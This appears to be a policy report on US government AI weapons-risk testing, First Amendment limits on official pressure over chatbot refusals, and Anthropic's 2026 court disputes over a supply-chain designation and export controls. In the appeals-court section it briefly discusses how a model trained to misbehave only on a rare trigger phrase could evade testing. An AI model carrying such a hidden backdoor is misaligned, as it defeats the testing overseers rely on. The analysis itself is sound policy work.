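The laboratories have the strongest case for a small, permanent programme that tests AI models for nuclear risks, with a deadline and an annual report, much as NSM-25 required. For biological and chemical weapons, they could contribute to tests that CAISI leads. In the table, "only" means that no other body has both the knowledge and the legal authority to do the work, and "nothing shown" means that the public evidence does not establish a task that only the laboratories can do.

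| Type of weapon | What only a national laboratory can do | What it can do well | What others do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: weapon design | With the NNSA, judge answers against Restricted Data and identify the subjects a filter should cover | Run repeated tests on secure computers | Build the filter, write invented prompts and supply secure cloud computing |
| Nuclear: theft and sabotage | Nothing shown | Check scenarios against secret knowledge of how sites protect material | Run unclassified planning exercises |
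| Radiological | Nothing shown, except where an answer involves Restricted Data | Add classified threat information to a test | Run uplift trials, retrain the model and test it again |
| Biological | Nothing shown | Run trials with expert scientists, use secret accounts of attackers, and look for weaknesses in DNA screening | Run trials with novices, write question sets and test troubleshooting |
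| Chemical | Nothing shown | Assess production and dispersal in a classified setting | Write chemistry questions and compare attack plans made with and without AI |

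## The First Amendment: when advice to a developer becomes coercion

If CAISI or the national laboratories take on more testing, officials will more often advise companies on what their models should refuse to answer. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, restrains governments and not private businesses, so a company may make its model refuse any question the company chooses. A legal problem arises when an official pressures a company into a refusal that the government could not have ordered.

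American law lets officials persuade companies but not threaten them. Advice about weapons is usually lawful. Demands about how AI models answer political questions are much more likely to be unlawful, and a state attorney general made such a demand in 2025.

### Whether a chatbot's answers are speech

Limits on informal pressure matter only if the First Amendment covers what a model writes, or at least people's access to it. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that it covers both. On access, he cites *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee sent in a card asking for it. He argues that if Americans have a right to receive a magazine from Peking, they also have a right to receive text from a chatbot.

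Barthold uses *Smith v. California* (1959) to answer the possible objection that people have a right only to whatever is left after the government has regulated the source. In that case, the Court refused to hold a bookseller responsible for the contents of every book in his shop, because he would have stocked fewer books and his customers would have lost access to lawful ones.

Barthold's other argument is that an AI developer makes choices similar to a social media platform's when it selects training data and decides what a model should refuse. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as a form of expression. FIRE, a free speech organisation, argues in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that without First Amendment protection the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell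 people.

Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, reply that speech requires a speaker who means something by it. A painting is speech, but paint spilled on paper by accident is not, and a police officer can throw the paper away. Developers don't intend any particular sentence that a model produces, and they tell users that its answers do not represent the company's views. The model itself has no intentions. The paper argues that if nobody is speaking, users have no right to listen.

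The disagreement is about whether the origin of a text matters or only its effect on the reader. The older cases don't settle this, because humans wrote every text in them. At a September 2026 briefing held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Barthold pointed out that Americans have a right to read Aristotle, even though Aristotle, a Greek who died more than 2,000 years ago, has no First Amendment rights. This shows that readers can have a right to a text whose author has no rights. But Aristotle meant what he wrote, so the example does not rebut Atkinson and colleagues' argument.

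The argument Atkinson and colleagues make is weakest for refusals. A developer may not intend any given sentence about chemistry, but it does intend its model not to explain how to make nerve agents. They accept that protection becomes more likely the more closely a developer directs the output, but add that an "insignificant filter" would not be enough. A company that builds a classifier for nuclear questions has made a deliberate choice, but it is debatable whether that choice expresses anything.

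Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center took a middle position at the briefing. She said that some of what developers do to create a chatbot is expressive, that many of the things they do are not, and that the hard part will be telling them apart.

### What courts have decided

The best-known ruling came in May 2025, in a case against Character Technologies, whose chatbots play fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued the company after her teenage son, who had had long conversations with one of the chatbots, killed himself. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. The judge agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was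 speech, as quoted in FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The case later settled, so no higher court reviewed her decision.

Elon Musk's company xAI has brought several First Amendment challenges to state AI laws, and none has settled the issue. In March 2026, a court refused to suspend a California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. The judge found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that this is different from finding the law constitutional. In September, a court in Minnesota refused to suspend a ban on software that makes fake nude images. Its main reasons were that xAI had waited three months to sue and would not suffer irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The company has appealed.

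A ruling on social media may be more relevant to chatbots. On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law that restricts personalised feeds for children. Meta, TikTok and Google had argued that choosing which videos to recommend was their own expression. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* quotes Davila describing the feeds as "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He contrasted them with the platforms' community guidelines, which contain moral judgements. A rule that a model must not help with bombs looks much more like those guidelines than like a personalised feed. If other judges followed Davila, a developer would have a better First Amendment argument for its refusals than for its ordinary answers.

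Private lawsuits may produce the first clear ruling on dangerous facts. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* reports a count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. Its main precedent is a case in which two people needed liver transplants after trusting a mushroom guide. A federal appeals court would not hold the publisher liable, partly because such liability would make people afraid to write about anything that might lead to injury. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI makes a related argument in suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, saying that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. One victim's widow replies that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct.

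If courts decide that a model's outputs are not speech and that users have no right to receive them, officials could press developers to change those outputs with little First Amendment risk. But officials can't count on that outcome, so any who want their advice to survive a lawsuit should assume that the First Amendment applies.

### Persuasion and threats

Lawyers call informal government pressure jawboning. The word entered American politics in the 1960s, when critics accused President Kennedy of threatening antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts to hold down steel prices. It now mostly refers to pressure on companies that carry other people's speech.

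The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from indecent books. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone, but it sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer then visited to ask what they had done about the list. One distributor stopped selling the books, and their publishers sued. The Supreme Court ruled that the commission was running a system of informal censorship, regardless of how it described its letters.

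*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to a regulator with real power. Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator when a gunman killed 17 people at a Florida school in 2018. The NRA alleged that she privately offered to be more lenient about unrelated insurance violations by the insurer Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. Vullo could criticise the NRA and enforce insurance law, but she could not use her enforcement powers to punish or suppress the group's advocacy. The ruling let the lawsuit continue, but in 2025 an appeals court found Vullo immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

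Judges look at the whole exchange to decide whether an official made a threat, and they commonly weigh four things:

- the official's choice of words and tone;
- whether the official has power over the recipient;
- whether the recipient understood the message as a threat;
- whether the official mentioned bad consequences for refusing.

No single factor is decisive. The more direct an official's power over a company, the less the official has to say for the company to feel threatened.

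Even a strong case on these factors fails if the plaintiff lacks standing to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued, claiming that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled that they lacked standing and did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone. The platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts and had started doing so before many of the contacts with officials. To get a court order against future pressure, a plaintiff has to trace a specific restriction to a specific official and show that the same thing is likely to happen again.

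Chatbot users would find this very difficult. Suppose a developer has refused questions about nerve agents since 2023, receives a government list of chemical risks in 2025, and then blocks a chemistry student's question. The student would have to show that the list caused the refusal, when the company's older policy explains it equally well. She probably wouldn't know the list existed. The developer would know about it and could sue much more easily, but it may not want to take to court a government that regulates it or buys its products.

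Lakier, in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (2026), reads *Vullo* to mean that officials may never deliberately use threats or promised benefits to get around the First Amendment, however small the threat or benefit and whether or not it works. Some courts had previously asked whether the pressure was strong enough to "overwhelm" the company. Lakier thinks this test let officials off too easily, because businesses often give in to pressure that a judge would consider mild. She admits that lower courts may not follow her reading, since the justices focused on the facts and did not expressly reject the earlier decisions.

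Her rule still gives officials considerable freedom. Large media and technology companies have great power over public debate and usually exist to make a profit, and Lakier argues that some government pressure serves democracy by making them respond to public concerns. Officials have also long appealed to journalists' sense of civic duty when asking them not to publish information that could harm national security. On this view, an elected official may say publicly and angrily that no chatbot should explain how to spread anthrax, and voters may have elected the official to say such things. The appeal becomes unlawful if the official adds a threat or an inducement to get around the First Amendment.

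### What is different about weapons information

An order that stops speech before anyone hears it is a prior restraint, the form of censorship that American courts most distrust. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that the Nixon administration had not met the "heavy burden" of justifying an order to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The few accepted grounds for a prior restraint include obscenity, incitement to violence and some threats to national security.

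The government got such an order in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland had worked out much of how a hydrogen bomb operates from public sources and interviews, and *The Progressive* magazine planned to publish his article. The Justice Department sued under the Atomic Energy Act, the law that created Restricted Data. Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would curtail the magazine's freedom to publish, while wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war.

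Six months later, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government dropped its case and the magazine published the article. No appeals court ruled on Warren's order, so it is a weak precedent, but it shows that a judge may accept a prior restraint on bomb designs even when a private person derived them from public sources, as a chatbot would. The order became pointless once similar information was in print, and an order against an AI model would face the same problem once people had downloaded the model.

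Congress has also made it a crime to teach someone how to make or use an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute that information, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Prosecutors have to prove either that the defendant intended the information to be used in a federal crime of violence, or that the defendant knew the particular person receiving it intended to use it that way. A chemistry professor whose student turns out to be a terrorist has not broken this law unless the professor had that intent or knowledge.

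A developer that sells a general chatbot would rarely meet either condition. It may be practically certain that a few of its millions of users are dangerous without knowing what any one of them intends. Monitoring could change this. If an employee read a flagged conversation in which someone described a planned attack, and the company left the account open, a prosecutor would have a much stronger argument about anything the model then taught that person. It would be wise for the company to set a rule for acting on flags before it starts collecting them.

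The Supreme Court has also been more willing to allow restrictions on help given to a particular recipient than on publication to everybody. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it upheld a ban on training and expert advice for foreign terrorist groups, even when the advice concerned peaceful activities. A chatbot's answer has features of both, because it is a private reply to one person, but anyone else who asks can get much the same reply.

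Published science is much harder to restrict. The government can classify its own research and attach conditions to the work it funds, but biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data, and a federal policy from 1985 leaves most unclassified basic research open. When two teams made bird flu spread between ferrets in 2011, a government advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out important details. The journals held the papers back during the debate that followed, though the government never ordered them to. The board dropped its objection to revised versions in 2012, and both journals published them.

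A model can do more with published papers than a library can, because it finds the relevant passages, explains them and answers follow-up questions. The government may have a stronger case for restricting this kind of help than for restricting the papers themselves, but courts have not yet said so.

These differences also affect what officials can ask for informally. Under *Vullo*, officials may not do indirectly what the First Amendment bars them from doing directly. Officials who press a company to withhold Restricted Data can cite a statute, which they usually cannot do for a published virology paper. Even with bomb designs, officials are safer using the statute's procedures. In *Bantam Books*, the Supreme Court objected to the commission's method because it kept the decision away from a judge, even though some of the books may have been legally obscene.

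### An agency shares a list and the company decides

Suppose an agency gives a developer a list of biological subjects that worry its scientists, and explains why. The agency does not regulate the company or buy anything from it. The developer adopts half of the list and rejects the rest as too broad, and the agency does not complain.

This is persuasion, and it would be lawful even if every subject on the list came from a published journal. None of the four factors suggests a threat. The NNSA's indicator list for Anthropic's nuclear filter appears to be a similar case, since the company chose to use it. The bird flu papers were also handled in a similar way, with a government board advising and the editors deciding.

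The same arrangement could become coercive even if the list didn't change. If an official called every month to ask why the company had left out half of the subjects, and the official's department also controlled the company's export licences, the calls would start to resemble the police visits in Rhode Island.

A user might also argue that the agency had become a partner in the company's decision, for example by checking the filter's labels one at a time. Courts set a high bar for treating a private company's choice as the government's own. The company would strengthen its position by recording which of the agency's corrections it rejected and why.

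### An official hints about contracts

Suppose an official tells the developer, "I'd hate for this to come up when your contract is renewed." The official has named no penalty, and the company could pretend not to understand. But the official influences a valuable contract and has hinted at a bad consequence while asking for a change to the public chatbot. If the refusals concern lawful information, the official has probably broken the law.

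On Lakier's reading, it would not matter whether the contract was worth $50,000 or $500 million, or whether the company gave in. A promise of extra work would be as bad as a threat to take work away. A court using the older test might ask whether such a vague remark would have forced a large company to act.

The government has more freedom as a customer. The Energy Department may insist that the model it buys for its own staff refuse questions about weapon design. It has much less freedom to use the contract to control what the company offers everyone else. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make American groups adopt its view of prostitution as a condition of receiving money to fight AIDS. A lawful contract would therefore set requirements only for the version the agency is buying.

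The main obstacle to a coercion claim is proof. An official's hint in a private conversation leaves no written record, and a company that hopes to renew its government contract has a reason not to disclose it. Anthropic's dispute with the government over alleged retaliation, which the next section covers, reached a court partly because the officials had acted in public.

### A statute makes release depend on a test

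If Congress passed a law requiring models to pass a test for weapons knowledge before release, a court would review the law itself rather than informal pressure from officials. The developer would probably call the law a prior restraint. Atkinson and colleagues accept that a licensing system might be one if outputs are speech, and that a ban on telling users how to build a bomb might be one too.

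The result could depend on how the court classified the law. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law restricts no more speech than necessary. Intermediate scrutiny requires only an important interest and a reasonably close fit between that interest and the law. Courts have sometimes applied intermediate scrutiny to software when a law was aimed at what the code does rather than the ideas it expresses. A test of whether a model can run a hacking attack on its own fits that description fairly well, but a test of whether it explains virology looks more like a rule about content.

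Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, are optimistic about licensing because they expect courts to treat it as an "administrative" prior restraint, which the government can defend if the procedure has proper safeguards. They think the First Amendment probably protects the text that people use a model to produce, but not the model's weights. They are less hopeful about a law that classified AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear research, because the government would have to prove that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They also conclude that licensing would require a new law from Congress, because agencies probably lack the authority to set it up alone.

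The Supreme Court described the usual safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. It held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and carry the burden of proof there. An AI law modelled on this might give testers 30 days, let the company release the model if they missed the deadline, and require the agency to persuade a judge before extending the delay. A secret pass mark would make the law harder to defend, because a developer cannot easily challenge a standard it cannot see.

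The penalty would matter as well. A model that gives dangerous answers about nerve agents also answers millions of harmless questions, so if a filter could stop the dangerous answers, banning the whole model would restrict far more speech than necessary. A law that required a working filter would be easier to defend. Users can remove the filters from an open model, so in that case the government could argue more convincingly that only delaying the release would work.

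The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would probably raise fewer problems than full licensing, because a company could still release a model that did badly.

### An agency asks for different political answers

Suppose a testing agency has a developer's unreleased model for a month. At the end of a meeting about pathogens, an official remarks that the model is unfair to the president and asks the developer to correct this. The developer expects the agency's report the following week.

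The government could not lawfully order this change, because punishing a viewpoint is the clearest violation of the First Amendment. An official may still criticise a chatbot's politics in a speech or letter. But the request is dangerous in this setting, because the company shared its model trusting the agency with a security problem, and it can't tell whether its answer about the president will affect the report on pathogens. A judge who considered only the official's polite words would miss most of the pressure.

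Officials have already tried to influence political answers in other ways. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from several chatbot makers, including OpenAI, after chatbots ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. In his letter to OpenAI, he threatened an investigation and cited Trump's record, including moving the US embassy to Jerusalem, as evidence that the ranking was objectively wrong. FIRE's *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* criticises him for calling the ranking a misrepresentation to consumers, which turned a political opinion into possible grounds for a fraud case.

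Bailey's letter looks coercive under the factors that courts weigh. An attorney general can investigate a company under consumer protection law, and Bailey said that he might. He filed no lawsuit, and it is unclear whether OpenAI changed any answers because of the letter, but on Lakier's reading an attempt at coercion would be enough. Bailey had represented Missouri in *Murthy*, where he argued that federal officials had gone too far by pressing platforms to remove posts.

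Later that month, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It directs agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that should not shape a model's answers. The order is easier to defend than Bailey's threat because it applies only to federal purchases and because developers can meet part of it by disclosing documents such as the instructions they give a model.

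The practical effect may be wider, though, because training a large model is expensive and a developer may sell much the same model to the government and the public. If the developer retrains that model to win federal contracts, the public also gets a model that follows the government's idea of neutrality. The developer could avoid this by making a separate version for the government or by giving the government's copy its own instructions. An agency that accepted either would have a stronger legal position.

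The administration argued broadly against coercing developers when it joined xAI's lawsuit over Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, explains that xAI objects to having to alter the training and answers of its chatbot, Grok, to suit the state's views. In Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026), a Justice Department official accuses such states of coercing companies into producing "harmful products". Colorado's law would bind every developer it covers, while the federal order affects only those that want to sell to the government, though a company that depends on federal contracts may be under just as much pressure to comply. The court has not ruled on xAI's claim, because both sides agreed to delay enforcement.

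### Protecting a weapons channel from misuse

The safest way to keep political requests out of weapons advice is to give officials a short list of permitted subjects. They could use the channel to discuss only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The list should describe tasks, such as enriching uranium or making a virus more infectious. A phrase like "harmful nuclear content" would be too loose, since an official could stretch it to cover criticism of nuclear policy. A narrow list would not make a threat lawful, but it would clearly exclude a request about the president, and an employee could refuse that request without having to argue about constitutional law.

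Written requests would help prove coercion. In *Murthy*, the plaintiffs had thousands of pages of messages and still could not connect them to particular restrictions. A useful request form would therefore record what the agency asked for and why, the company's previous policy, and what the company then did. An official who wanted to make a threat would do so by telephone, so companies would also need a rule to ignore and report unwritten requests. Nuclear requests would have to stay on classified systems, where an inspector general or a judge could read them.

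A public log would let outsiders see how often officials used the channel. FIRE's proposed SMART Act would require federal officials to disclose their communications with online services, including chatbots, about moderating content. Full disclosure of communications about nuclear weapons would reveal the list of subjects that the NNSA wants to protect. A shorter entry would avoid this: "March 2027, Energy Department to company A, nuclear, four changes requested, three adopted." Readers would learn nothing useful about bombs, but they could see if the number of requests suddenly rose or if a company had never refused one. The federal law would not have covered Bailey, a state official, and FIRE suggests that states pass their own versions.

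Separating testers from the officials who buy from developers or punish them would do most to prevent coercion, because developers would then have no reason to hear advice as a threat. The two groups are far from separate today, since the departments that oversee CAISI, the national laboratories and the NSA also restrict developers' exports or buy their products. All of these departments answer to the president, so no reorganisation within the executive branch could make the separation complete.

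Complete separation would also be unwise, because the officials responsible for public safety would need to know if testers found that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. A workable rule would let testers report what a model can do but not whether its developer had accepted their advice. For example, a contracting officer could learn that a model was dangerous but not that the company had turned down a suggested filter.

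The other safeguards depend on someone enforcing them. Lakier points out that many companies will never sue, because the relationships that make them give in to pressure also make them keep quiet. She argues that other parts of government must help to police that pressure. An inspector general could read the full requests each year, question company staff in private and tell Congress whether anyone had mentioned a contract, a licence or an investigation. Users would still find it hard to bring their own cases after *Murthy*, but the review would not require a company to accuse its own customer.

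## Anthropic's disputes with the US government in 2026

In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow two military uses of Claude. In June, the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most capable models, and the company shut the models down for nearly three weeks. A California court found that the February ban was unlawful retaliation, but an appeals court in Washington upheld a narrower exclusion from defence work. Neither dispute is known to have started with a test for weapons knowledge, but the first interrupted the NNSA's work with Anthropic, and both give developers a reason to be careful about what they tell the government.

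### From a contract term to a government-wide ban

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, describes a good relationship between the government and Anthropic at first. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, the department signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms prohibited the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

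In autumn 2025, the Defense Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

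Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

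The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this rule would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

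Hegseth then made formal designations under section 3252 of the military procurement code and section 4713 of the federal contracting code. Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 9 March, Anthropic challenged the first designation in the California court and the second in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

### What the California court decided

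On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation. She did not require the Defense Department to use Claude. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and decided to make the injunction permanent.

Lin's First Amendment ruling is about retaliation. Retaliation is related to the informal pressure discussed in the previous section, but it happens after a company has spoken. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. Lin found all three. The government acted a day after Amodei's public statement, and Hegseth complained in his announcement of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a four-page memo, the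 only analysis behind the designation, that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had quietly refused the contract term. Lin rejected this because the restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone in the department calling them a security risk. Michael was also still negotiating on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, when he wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". This makes it hard to believe that he considered Anthropic a saboteur.

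Lin also relied on the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. The government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work, which normally required giving the company notice and a chance to respond first. Lin found no emergency that justified skipping this step. A response might have mattered, because Michael's memo assumed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, while Anthropic's undisputed evidence was that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it.

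Lin also ruled that the designation broke the law it was based on. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She read this as covert action, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The law also requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered, and Hegseth had not done so. The department's rules call for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban military contractors from all business with Anthropic.

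Lin ruled against Anthropic in part, rejecting its argument that Trump's order violated the separation of powers and ruling for several agencies that had taken only temporary steps or no action.

She also left open whether the First Amendment protects a model's outputs. She did not need to decide this because the speech in this case was what Anthropic and Amodei said about Claude. She also did not rule on Anthropic's separate claims that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint. A developer can therefore cite her judgment if officials punish it for criticising them, but the judgment is much less useful for objecting to officials changing what its model says.

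The Defense Department also remains free to choose another supplier, as Lin said several times. Her injunction does not stop agencies from lawfully ending their contracts with Anthropic, but it bars them from punishing the company for its speech.

### The government's case

The administration's main argument is that elected officials and their appointees should choose among the military actions that Congress and the courts consider lawful. On this view, if a supplier can prohibit some of those actions, an unelected company executive has a say in how the country fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage.

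Michael gave the example of a meeting in December 2025 at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders proposed that the department call the company when it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. A commander under attack might not have time to call, though Anthropic may have considered the proposal flexible. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection.

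The government also argued that judges should defer to the department on security because predicting threats to military systems is the department's job. Lin accepted that courts should defer on national security, but she wanted evidence of a specific risk and found none.

The government's argument that AI models are opaque is the one most relevant to AI testing. Nobody can tell from a model's weights how it will behave in every situation. Michael's memo warned that the department would be operating a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors, meaning secret ways to control it. By the summer, the government had stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with an installed model, and argued instead that the company might secretly alter a future version before delivering it. Two of the three appeals judges took this concern seriously at the hearing in May. Bloomberg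 Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and that Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

The government is right that testing can't remove the need for trust. If a developer trained a model to misbehave only when it saw a particular rare phrase, the department could try a million prompts without that phrase and find nothing wrong. But every developer's models carry this risk, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors. The department also decides when to install each new version and tests it first with its cloud suppliers. The opacity of AI models is a reason to test them thoroughly and to have more than one supplier, but it doesn't explain why officials singled out Anthropic.

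The argument about military control is stronger, but it only justifies replacing Claude in military systems. It doesn't explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor had to stop using it for unrelated work.

### The appeals court's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the military's supply of AI during a conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two to one.

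The result depended partly on a difference between the two laws. Section 3252 is about adversaries, but section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Katsas, joined by Rao, held that Anthropic manipulated Claude in the law's sense when it trained the model not to perform certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). On this reading, the company's motive is irrelevant. Katsas wrote that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

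The majority also accepted that milder measures would not have been enough. It agreed that the department had skipped steps the law requires before an exclusion, but called the error harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

| Issue | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
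| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" acting covertly | "Any person", whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Missing procedures | Serious errors | Harmless |
| Practical result | Agencies may not enforce the wider ban or the section 3252 designation | The Defense Department may exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it |

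Both courts could be right about the laws, since the definitions differ. Their statements about motive are harder to reconcile, because they had much the same evidence. The difference in scope explains part of the disagreement. Anthropic's refusal of one term in a Pentagon contract can explain why the Pentagon excluded Claude from its own systems, but not why the president banned it in the rest of the government.

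Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage and did not mean to cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Her objection seems right to the extent that the designation did more than an ordinary change of supplier, since the department could have stopped buying Claude. The majority's best answer is that Claude could still have reached military systems through contractors, though Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules can also deal with risky subcontractors.

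Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 18 November the administration opposed the request, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance.

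The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive. Three cases are few to base a forecast on, but they show that the September ruling may not last.

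In California, the government appealed the preliminary injunction in April, and both sides then agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) reported no further action in the case after the permanent injunction. For now, the Defense Department can keep Claude out of its systems and contracts, but other agencies may use it.

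### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

The second dispute began in June 2026, the month Anthropic launched Fable 5. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, writes that the government banned all foreign nationals from using the new Mythos and Fable models, and that Anthropic shut the models down to comply. The suspension of Fable 5 therefore resulted from export controls, not from a voluntary safety pause. De Mooy, whose criticism of the cyber testing scheme was cited earlier, says the suspension lasted nineteen days.

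A ban on foreigners using a model could shut it down for everyone, because a company can often tell which country a user is in but seldom knows the user's citizenship. The company would have to block a French engineer in California while still serving an American in Paris. Anthropic may have decided that it could not check millions of customers quickly enough, or that its own foreign employees made compliance impractical, but it is unclear which problem was decisive.

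The legal basis is also unclear. EFF calls the measure an executive order, while Straight Arrow News described an order from the Commerce Department. A Commerce order is more likely to have bound Anthropic, since Commerce normally runs export controls on commercial technology, though the president could have directed it to act. Fable 5 was evidently available again by August, when Anthropic loosened its biology filters. It is not publicly known why the government allowed the models to return, or on what conditions.

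The government's stated reason was that Mythos-class models could find and exploit flaws in existing software. The concern was reasonable, given how many vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found in April. A hostile intelligence service could have done a lot of damage with such a model. The voluntary testing scheme gave officials no power to stop a release, while export controls took effect immediately.

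EFF replies that finding software flaws is "hardly a new feat" for a language model, that competitors were close behind, and that the government did not restrict other models with similar abilities. It also cites an open letter in which security experts warned that the controls kept defenders from using the best tools to fix flaws before attackers found them. The argument that the ability isn't new is weak, since a model that finds thousands of flaws poses a different problem from one that finds a few. The objection to unequal treatment is much stronger, because if the danger came from an ability, the government could have set a threshold for that ability and applied it to every developer.

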